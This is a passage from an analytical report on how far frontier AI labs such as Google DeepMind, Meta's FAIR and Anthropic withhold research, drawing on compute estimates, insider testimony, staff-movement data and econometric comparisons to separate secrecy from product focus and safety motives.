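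Training compute is easier to recover because outsiders can often estimate it. Epoch AI has three methods for doing this, which require different amounts of information from the developer.

The most precise is to count the calculations. For a model like GPT-3, training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the total is about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

Anyone could do this in 2020 using two numbers from the paper. The GPT-4 report gives neither number, and the GPT-6 Astra documents give only a lower limit for the data, so nobody can do it for either model using OpenAI's reports.

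If the parameter count or the amount of data is missing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run. For Astra, OpenAI's announcement gives the number of chips as more than 100,000. But the estimate for a 120-day run would be four times that for a 30-day run, and the fraction of maximum speed adds more uncertainty.

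As a last resort, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. If a new model performs about as well as an older one whose compute is known, it can infer that the two needed similar amounts. This works even when a developer discloses nothing, but it relies on labs having similar methods. If a lab found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute and kept it secret, an estimate based on test scores would be ten times too high and would not reveal the discovery.

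That is a serious problem for measuring withheld research, because efficient training methods are among the most valuable things a lab can hide. In an example from Stanford HAI, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI attributes OLMo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of its training data.

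## Testimony and stated reasons from inside the labs

Some lab employees know about training methods that their lab keeps secret, and since 2023 a few people at the labs have told reporters how their employers delay or block papers. The companies have also given reasons for withholding information. These accounts can reveal motives, which publication counts can't. But most come from a handful of anonymous people who chose to talk, and companies have an interest in making their motives look good.

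### Google's new rule in 2023

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told the company's research division that it would now share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported the change in May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

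This is good evidence of strategic secrecy. Dean was explaining the rule to colleagues, not to the press, so he had less reason to make it sound nobler than it was. The account also doesn't come only from people with a grievance, since many of the colleagues seem to have approved. They posted cheerful emoji during the live stream, and one who attended told the Post, "OpenAI was beating us at our own game."

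The reporters interviewed 11 current and former employees, and review had apparently already tightened for people working on language models. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and one former researcher described repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Brian Kihoon Lee, whom Google had laid off in January, discussed the change in a signed blog post. He argued that publishing helps the whole field grow in peacetime, but that in wartime a company also has to consider how fast its competitors' share of the field is growing.

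Some employees worried instead that managers could use the extra approval to suppress controversial papers. They cited a 2020 study of the harms of large language models, co-written by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. Blocking a paper like that would protect Google's reputation rather than its technology.

Google can't have applied Dean's rule to all its research. It listed over 170 papers at NeurIPS 2023, and it is unlikely that most of them described work already in a product. Either the rule covered only research that Google considered commercially important, or managers made many exceptions.

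### DeepMind's rules in 2025

Dean's announcement applied to Google's own researchers, since DeepMind was still a separate unit. Two years later, after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the Financial Times reported new rules at the combined lab, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. They said tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish studies about AI.

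Some of the details come from fewer sources. In the excerpt Slashdot reproduced, two people said researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. The six-month embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, so its effect depends on how broadly DeepMind uses that word.

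ITdaily's summary of the article, *Gemini Above All*, distinguishes between employees who could not publish a paper at all and those who could publish only after a delay. Sherwood News' summary, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, reports that the lab held back work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as work that showed Google's performing badly. Withholding the work on OpenAI's weaknesses seems odd for a company trying to beat OpenAI. Perhaps DeepMind didn't want to help OpenAI fix its models, or perhaps it wanted to avoid a public quarrel. Employees who know that a manager blocked a paper may still have to guess the reason.

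The embargo is milder in one respect than Dean's rule, under which a discovery that never reached a product would stay secret for good. But six months is a long time in this field. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between April and November 2026, so a training method could easily be out of date by the time competitors read about it. The authors also risk another lab publishing the same idea first, which was already a worry at Google in 2023.

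According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. A blog summary of the article, *Shifting Tides*, adds that the company pointed to the hundreds of papers it publishes each year and presented the changes as a way to give researchers clarity earlier. DeepMind thus conceded that its policies changed, and its reply is compatible with most of what the scientists said, since a few blocked papers would barely change a total that large.

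### How representative are the sources?

Seven scientists are a small and probably unusual sample. Someone whose paper DeepMind blocked has more reason to talk to a reporter than someone whose paper was approved in a week. Former employees may now work for a competitor. Authors also don't always know why a paper was turned down, because a manager may give the same answer whether they think it is weak or too valuable to release.

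These biases make the problem look bigger than it is, but at least one other bias makes it look smaller. A researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper, which leaves no blocked paper to report. So the accounts are decent evidence that DeepMind tightened its rules, but very poor evidence of how many papers the field lost.

The Washington Post and the Financial Times found similar motives two years apart, which strengthens the evidence for those motives. The many later articles about DeepMind's rules add no further support because nearly all of them are based on a single report.

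### Meta's FAIR lab

Yann LeCun co-founded Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that Meta had begun requiring an additional review of FAIR's research before publication. It also reported that Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research externally, which can help competitors.

The number of people behind each of the main claims about Google and Meta is small.

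| Claim | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Google will share papers only after using the work in products (2023) | Two people with knowledge of the meeting |
| DeepMind has made publishing harder (2025) | Seven current and former scientists |
| DeepMind is most reluctant to share useful innovations and results unflattering to Gemini | Three former researchers |
| DeepMind researchers often have to persuade several staff members | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
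| FAIR faces an additional review (2025) | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Some members of FAIR see the review as a new restriction | Six people familiar with the matter |

FAIR was also losing staff and independence. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) reports that a memo in August 2025 set out a plan to turn FAIR into an "innovation engine" for TBD Lab, the small team that trains Meta's largest models. The source is fairly weak, but the cuts that followed fit the memo's description. In October, Meta eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that Alexandr Wang, one of the division's leaders, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

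R&D World reports that the cuts hit FAIR, along with product and infrastructure teams, and left just under 3,000 people in the division, which lost roughly one job in six. TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Some insiders described FAIR as "dying a slow death", although earlier in the year LeCun had called the same period a new beginning.

If FAIR publishes fewer papers after 2025, the extra review will be only one of several possible reasons. The lab has fewer people, and Meta wants them to spend more of their time improving its models. The review also can't easily explain why Llama 4 has no technical report, because Meta released the model months before anyone reported the new rule.

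The departures are even harder to interpret. LeCun told colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist, and two of The Information's sources connected this with the changes. But The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives another partial reason: Meta had named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence labs. LeCun also disagreed with Meta's reliance on large language models. Any of these could make a senior scientist think about leaving.

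Joëlle Pineau, who had helped build FAIR since 2017, left on May 30, 2025, before the new review. In her farewell post, she called the job "the professional experience of a lifetime" and gave no firm plans, according to The Decoder's *Meta's top AI researcher Joëlle Pineau to depart amid rising political tensions*. Counting her departure as a protest against publication rules would be a mistake.

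### Redactions at Anthropic

There is much less public testimony about how OpenAI reviews its technical papers. The clearest evidence of its motives is still the GPT-4 report, which cites both competition and safety without indicating how much each mattered. Anthropic also gives both kinds of reason and has recently provided a more detailed example.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, unusually deep access to internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information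 that could accelerate other AI developers."

That reason could be about risk, since a company that thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe would not want to help others go faster. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead would redact the same passages and could truthfully give the same explanation.

Three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had distinguished the two motives, writing that it couldn't share everything relevant to safety because some information could be useful to malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it had seen, which includes measurements of pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute. So at least some of the redacted evidence is probably of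 the kind Anthropic called commercially sensitive. The concern about risk may still be sincere, since the same information can be both commercially sensitive and dangerous to share.

A company usually looks better withholding research to protect the public than to protect its revenue, so Anthropic's admission of commercial motives is more believable than a statement about safety alone would have been. The same applies to Dean's remarks about OpenAI.

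The redactions are weaker evidence of a decline. No lab routinely published its internal measurements in 2018, and Anthropic let an outside team examine its own, which is more than most companies have done. METR had also accepted redactions before. Lucas Sato explained on the forum LessWrong that METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some details of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, with no effect on the conclusions. The material missing in 2026 mattered much more, but METR had also seen far more of it.

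Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a larger improvement than the previous trend would have predicted, and the company wanted to show that AI hadn't caused the jump by speeding up its research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had interviewed the people involved and was confident that the gains it could identify came from human researchers, but that it couldn't give public evidence for this because the details of the advance were "research-sensitive".

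Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had found something that made its models considerably better, and declined to describe it. This is about as direct as evidence of withheld core research gets, because it comes from the company itself rather than from an anonymous source or an inference from a missing paper. Anthropic withheld the details even though publishing them would have strengthened its argument. We can't tell from the term "research-sensitive" whether it was more worried about competitors or about risk.

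### DeepMind's turn to products

Since the 2023 merger, DeepMind has moved steadily closer to Google's products. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a former DeepMind researcher complained that the company had come to care more about products than about research for the public.

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff were published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. One executive therefore runs both the research and the products that use it. Hassabis called DeepMind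 "the AI engine room of Google", though he and Pichai also praised its scientific research, and neither mentioned publication.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the lab and moving power from London to its headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Either way, the reorganisation came too late to affect the conference and database counts made so far.

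The break-up of the AlphaFold team is a more concrete example. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors over the previous year. The Chinese news site Ifeng summarised the article in *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). DeepMind confirmed it had moved people to Gemini-based projects and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

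Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said on the record that the lab had spent nine years organising each project around a major scientific challenge with a clear goal, but that this strategy had changed. DeepMind was instead building Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Two of the AlphaFold researchers, John Jumper and Jonas Adler, spent part of 2026 on Code Strike, an internal team Google had set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Both then left for Anthropic.

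Kohli's explanation is useful evidence for product focus because a named executive is describing a deliberate change. But a simpler explanation for part of that change is that AlphaFold had done what DeepMind built it to do. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded the field's main prediction contest, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the break-up was "not surprising" given how DeepMind had defined the problem. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The public database and prediction server are still available. AlphaFold was also never core AI research, so breaking up its team doesn't show that DeepMind publishes less about how to build general models.

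### Researchers leaving DeepMind

Zeki Data, a British data firm, has tried to measure how researchers responded to changes at the labs. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and Nolan published the results in August 2026. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

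Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that these rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. This idea is reasonable, and some direct testimony from Google supports it. A few years earlier, the Post reported that a group of researchers had left Google because of limits on publishing.

The timing alone is poor evidence, though, partly because the ratio itself may be misleading. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, the first month of the quarter that Zeki uses as its starting point. If people who changed their profiles from Brain to DeepMind counted as new hires, the ratio of 12 was abnormally high. The ratio can also fall because hiring slows. A lab that hires 1,200 people and loses 100 has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 200 the next year and loses another 100, its ratio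 falls to 2 even though the same number of people left.

Google's figures fit that possibility. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, the company said that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Google chose which figures to release, and they cover the whole company, but they don't contradict Zeki's.

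Even if changes at DeepMind did lead more people to leave, publication rules were only one of many things that changed between 2023 and 2026. The employees Nolan interviewed mentioned aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at falling behind, low morale, and shares in companies that had not yet gone public, but not publication rules. Axios's sources said that Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon often came up in exit interviews, though Google denied that people were leaving in large numbers over it.

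The researchers' destinations also count against publication rules as the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Someone who quit mainly for the freedom to publish would be unlikely to choose any of these. Zeki's suggestion could still be right in a weaker form. If DeepMind used to keep people by letting them publish, and then became more like its competitors, it would have had to keep them with money instead, and Anthropic and OpenAI could offer the prospect of much more money.

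A breakdown by speciality might have helped, because an embargo on generative AI papers should bother language-model researchers more than roboticists. Zeki found that specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind and 15.6% of those joining. Two people joined for each one who left, so 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 arrivals about 31. DeepMind was therefore probably still gaining them, though more slowly than it gained other staff, whereas Nolan describes a net loss. These specialists are also the people competitors most want to hire, so they might have been harder to keep under any publication rules.

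## Comparisons that could tell the causes apart

Testimony suggests that several causes are reducing what the labs publish, but it doesn't show how many papers each one removes. Estimating that would require measurements whose results depend on which cause is at work, and a lab's total number of papers isn't one of them.

### Papers as a product of five numbers

We can write a lab's count for one year as a product:

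counted papers = researchers × publishable results each × share written up × share cleared × share placed in counted outlets

A paper is cleared if it passes internal review, and the counted outlets are whichever conferences, journals or preprint servers a study covers. Take an invented lab with 1,000 researchers who each produce one publishable result every two years. They write up half of their results, the lab clears 80% of the drafts, and 80% of the cleared papers go to counted outlets:

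1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 160

If any one of the five numbers falls by a quarter, the count drops to 120. An outsider who knows only the total can't tell whether the lab lost 250 researchers, moved people to products so that they had fewer results or less time to write, started refusing 40% of drafts instead of 20%, or put more of its papers on its own website.

Staff growth can also offset stricter review, so a steady paper count is poor evidence that review has stayed the same. If this lab's staff grew by 27% in a year, as Zeki Data estimates DeepMind's did, it could cut the share of papers it clears from 80% to 63% and still publish 160.

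Outsiders can estimate a lab's staff and search its website for uncounted papers, but the other three numbers are mostly available only to people inside the lab. A lab could help by disclosing how many drafts its reviewers receive and how many they clear. These figures could still mislead, because the share cleared may rise if researchers respond to stricter rules by submitting only drafts they expect to pass.

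### Refusals and delays

Tighter review and strategic secrecy both reduce the share of papers a lab clears for publication, so only the pattern of which papers it refuses can distinguish them. Suppose a lab used to clear 200 papers a year, 40 of them core, and now clears 170.

| Invented lab | Core papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| After stricter review of everything | 34 | 136 | 170 |
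| After secrecy about core research | 10 | 160 | 170 |

The total is the same in both cases, but secrecy removes 75% of the core papers, while general strictness removes only 15%. The two causes would be harder to tell apart in real refusals, since a strict committee might also dislike core papers for scientific reasons.

An embargo could produce the same 170, but only for a year. If the lab delays 30% of its 200 annual papers by six months, 30 of those 60 papers slip from the first year into the second, and the annual total then returns to 200.

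The embargo could still cause a lasting fall as a side effect. Researchers may give up on a delayed paper if another lab publishes the same idea first, and if this happened to one delayed paper in ten, the lab would lose six papers a year. Growth also has a small effect, since a lab whose output grows by 20% a year would stay almost 3% below its normal count for as long as the embargo lasted.

### What each explanation predicts

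The explanations differ more clearly when we look at several measures together.

| Explanation | Subject mix | Delay before release | Detail in papers | Papers per researcher | Papers by people who leave for a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter review of everything | Little change | Longer for all subjects | Little change | Lower in all teams | Recover quickly |
| Strategic secrecy | Less core research | Longer for core research | Less about training methods | Lower in core teams | Core papers recover quickly |
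| Product focus | Fewer open-ended projects | No change | No change | Lower among people moved to products | Recover slowly |
| Other outlets | Depends on what moves to posts | Shorter | Often less | Lower, unless the count includes posts | Return to conferences |
| Safety | Fewer papers on dangerous methods | Longer for those papers | Less about those methods | Slightly lower | Authors may still avoid those methods |

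These predictions are inferences from how each cause would work, not findings. The predictions about people who leave a lab assume that they can't take their old results with them but can soon start similar work. Someone who has spent three years on a product may need longer to find a new research subject.

Publication delay and the level of detail in papers are the best measures for separating secrecy from product focus, because shifting to products gives a lab no reason to hold back a finished paper or cut the training method from it. The mix of subjects is less reliable, since a lab that moves its core researchers to products will stop publishing core papers even without any secrecy.

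Safety concerns and commercial secrecy are harder to separate as causes, but safety research offers one test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, is fairly unproblematic to publish. Some work on defending models against attacks is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it. A lab that withholds papers mainly for safety should publish its interpretability work and hold back some of its defensive work. If it also holds back harmless methods for making training cheaper, competition is a more likely motive.

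A drop in publications on one subject has revealed secrecy before. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission and found almost none, although it had been one of the busiest subjects in physics three years earlier. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The war had taken many physicists away from their research, but that couldn't easily explain why so little was being published on fission in particular.

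AI is a harder case because universities and Chinese developers still publish on training methods, so the subject hasn't disappeared from the literature. The equivalent evidence would be a subject that one lab stops publishing on while it remains common in papers from elsewhere.

### DeepMind before and after the 2025 rules

The rules that DeepMind reportedly tightened in 2025 invite a before-and-after comparison, with other labs as controls:

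effect = (DeepMind after − DeepMind before) − (controls after − controls before)

If DeepMind's core papers fell from 100 a year to 70 while those of similar labs fell from 100 to 90, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 papers, which is DeepMind's drop of 30 minus the other labs' drop of 10. The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected all the labs, such as a change in conference rules.

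The comparison works only if the other labs didn't tighten their own rules at the same time, and they may well have. Meta reportedly added a review of FAIR's papers in the same year and also cut the lab's staff. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* describes corporate labs as turning towards blogs and internal product launches. If secrecy also caused the controls' loss of ten papers, the true effect of secrecy at DeepMind was 30 papers, but subtracting the controls' loss would give only 20.

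Comparing DeepMind with universities would avoid that problem, but universities have no equivalent of Gemini that takes researchers away from papers. The comparison therefore couldn't separate the effects of the rules from those of DeepMind's turn to products.

Another option is to build a control out of many institutions. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, did something similar for an earlier shock, the unexpected success of deep learning in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the non-AI conferences, such as those on software engineering, to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the shock. They found that large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate. This is a large effect, since the same companies averaged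 only 23 papers a year per conference across computer science.

For DeepMind, the equivalent would be a weighted mix of universities and companies whose output had closely followed DeepMind's before 2025. But the lab has existed in its present form only since April 2023, which leaves about two years of data for finding a good match. Google's 2023 rule was already in place during those years, so they weren't a normal period either.

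A comparison within DeepMind looks more promising. The embargo reportedly covers strategic papers on generative AI, so a researcher could compare those with the lab's papers on robotics or biology, which are subject to many of the same pressures. DeepMind has also moved people from biology to Gemini, which should raise generative AI's share of its papers unless something stops them from publishing. A fall in that share would be decent evidence of secrecy, though people who work on a product may publish less anyway.

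Any of these designs would also need to check the trend before the change. Coakley and colleagues found that documentation in AI papers was already improving before conferences introduced checklists to encourage it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the checklists' effect.

### Following researchers between employers

Economists have already done a version of the comparison that tracks people. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved between universities, so that everyone had changed jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the others. They also obtained more than six times as many patents and earned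 63% more.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracked about 150,000 computer scientists through their publications and online career profiles. It compared people who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with people who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years later, the company group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the university group's. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

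These falls are large, but they mostly predate the supposed decline in openness. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves between 2004 and 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues required five years of data after each move, and their data end in 2023, so the moves they studied also happened by 2018. Even when the labs had a reputation for openness, joining a company usually meant publishing much less. To detect a change in the labs, someone would have to repeat the comparison for people who moved in, say, 2023 and see whether their output fell more steeply.

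The rise in patents suggests that many of these researchers were still producing new results. That counts against the idea that they stopped publishing because they had nothing to publish, though a company may also encourage patents on improvements too small for a paper.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate from the falls in output that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing because researchers chose these companies over universities. They treat the number cautiously because the researchers who joined companies had been publishing unusually fast beforehand. The estimate is too high if those researchers did so partly to get hired, since their output would have dropped anyway, and too low if their pace would have kept rising at a university.

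Studies disagree about the quality of the papers that industry researchers still publish. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big companies became more likely to produce highly cited AI papers, relative to those who took university jobs. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. That study used OpenAlex, and as Akcigit and colleagues point out, people who stop publishing disappear from publication records. Employment records still cover those people.

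The Census data also allow a rough comparison of output per person. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The average industry researcher therefore published about 40% as much as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as much in 2019. This probably exaggerates the change, because the study keeps counting people as researchers after their first paper, even if they later take an ordinary programming job. Still, the gap was widening well before Google or DeepMind reportedly changed its rules.

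Moves from labs to universities would be more useful for separating the causes. If people who leave DeepMind for universities start publishing core research within months, the lab's rules were probably what kept them from publishing, but if they take years, product work is a better explanation. The sample may be too small, though. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind, and several of those went to Anthropic, where they may face similar limits on publishing.

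### Dating results against their release

A long gap between finishing a paper and releasing it would be fairly direct evidence of an embargo, but it is hard to find out when the authors finished. A paper released in December that tests only models from the previous spring is probably several months old. Patent applications, dated code and products that already use the method can provide other clues.

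None of these is conclusive, since authors can be slow for ordinary reasons and can update their experiments while they wait. A good test would compare research topics within one lab. If DeepMind enforces its six-month embargo, the gaps for its strategic generative AI papers should mostly be six months or longer, while the gaps for its robotics papers should not.

Publication delays also don't account for results that a lab never releases. Suppose a lab has 100 core results, releases 50 immediately and 20 after six months, and keeps 30 secret. The average delay of the 70 published results is 1.7 months. If the lab then keeps the 20 delayed results secret too, the average delay falls to zero, so the lab looks faster and more open even though it has become more secretive.

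### When rivals use a company's research

Companies outside AI have faced the same choice for decades. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested whether companies produce less research when rivals use it. Their 2020 manuscript covers 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015, with about 800,000 papers and 1.3 million patents.

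They used patents to measure who benefited from a company's science. If a company's patent cites one of its own papers, the company has probably used the research itself. If another company's patent cites the paper, somebody else has used it, and the team gave that citation more weight when the two companies sold similar products. They then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(papers) = β₀ + β₁ ln(own use) + β₂ ln(rivals' use) + controls

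Both measures of use are from two years earlier, and the controls include the company's past research spending and patents. Because the equation uses logarithms, β₁ and β₂ give roughly the percentage change in papers for each 1% increase in use. The team estimated β₁ at 0.069 and β₂ at −0.076, so when rivals' use rises by 10%, the company publishes about 0.8% fewer papers.

This estimate could understate the effect. When a field becomes promising, a company may publish more in it while rivals also cite its work more, which would hide any tendency to cut back. The team therefore used differences in state tax credits for research, which lead rivals to invent and cite more without making the field more promising. With this method, β₂ was −0.146, nearly twice as large. They still don't claim to have shown that rivals' use of a company's research causes it to publish less.

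The response was also slow. When the equation included a separate term for each of the previous five years, rivals' use had almost no association with papers one year later and the strongest association four or five years later. Google's history roughly fits this pattern, since it published the transformer in 2017 and reportedly restricted its papers in 2023. However, a single case could easily be a coincidence.

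Corporate publications per dollar of sales fell by about 60% over the whole period. Arora and colleagues suggest that changes in who used the research could account for up to 40% of the fall in publications, which is probably too high. They seem to have multiplied the roughly 350% rise in rivals' citations by 0.146 to get about 50%, then subtracted 12% for companies' growing use of their own work. Multiplying like this is accurate only for small changes. In the equation itself, a 4.5-fold rise in rivals' use multiplies papers by 4.5 to the power of −0.146, or about 0.80, so papers fall by only 20% even before the subtraction.

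Arora and colleagues' idea carries over to AI labs better than their method does. The biggest problem is that they use publications to measure research. If a company publishes fewer papers, they can't tell whether it did less research or stopped publishing what it found, which is the distinction at issue for DeepMind and OpenAI. Their method combines everything after the number of researchers in the product of five numbers.

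Patents are also a poor record of how AI labs use each other's work, because a lab can adopt a rival's training method without patenting anything. And there are only about a dozen frontier labs, far too few to estimate an equation that needed data on thousands of companies.

A modified version that compares subjects within each lab might work. Cottier and colleagues' list of techniques in large language models shows which of Google's ideas its competitors adopted. If Google later cut its papers most in the subjects where rivals had benefited most, that would support strategic secrecy, since a general turn to products would not obviously produce that pattern. But someone would first have to extend the list beyond 2023.

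### Why companies publish at all

If companies had considered only how rivals might use their AI research, they would never have published so much of it. In the abstract for a 2022 seminar, *The Big Reveal*, Nur Ahmed starts his argument about incentives by noting that papers, unlike patents, give a company no property rights and make copying more likely. If Mohamed Abdalla is right about the transformer, even patents may not protect companies much.

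Ahmed thinks companies publish research because scientists want them to. When researchers are scarce, they can insist on publishing, and a company that refuses will struggle to hire. Ahmed tested this in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, using 200 million American job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. Companies trying to recruit AI researchers published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, but they chose papers with less commercial value.

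That last finding means recruitment and secrecy can operate together. A company can let its staff publish many papers to keep them happy while holding back the few that would help competitors.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and had their papers accepted with similar people whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. Employees therefore have a reason to want their names on papers, but competitors can use the same papers to find people to hire, which gives employers a reason to worry.

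Higher pay may have made scientists less insistent on openness. Akcigit and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. A lab that can pay that much has less need to offer the freedom to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their models, yet Zeki estimates that they have expanded much faster than DeepMind.

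Companies also gain from being part of the research community. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that publications improve a company's reputation with investors, customers and regulators. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), which Abdalla co-wrote, lists recruiting, grants, tax benefits and access to open-source research among the things big technology companies gain from working with universities and governments. It recommends a central database of researchers' financial ties to industry, which would also make it easier to decide which papers to credit to a company.

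A company may even want others to copy its methods. In *Publishing to Coordinate*, Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) propose that a company's AI papers help its suppliers adopt the technology, so that the whole supply chain can use it. The same reasoning applies to technical standards, since a format such as Google's Croissant is useful only if others adopt it. A lab with this motive would keep publishing formats, tools and tests after it stopped publishing training methods, so such papers are weak evidence that it is still open about core research.
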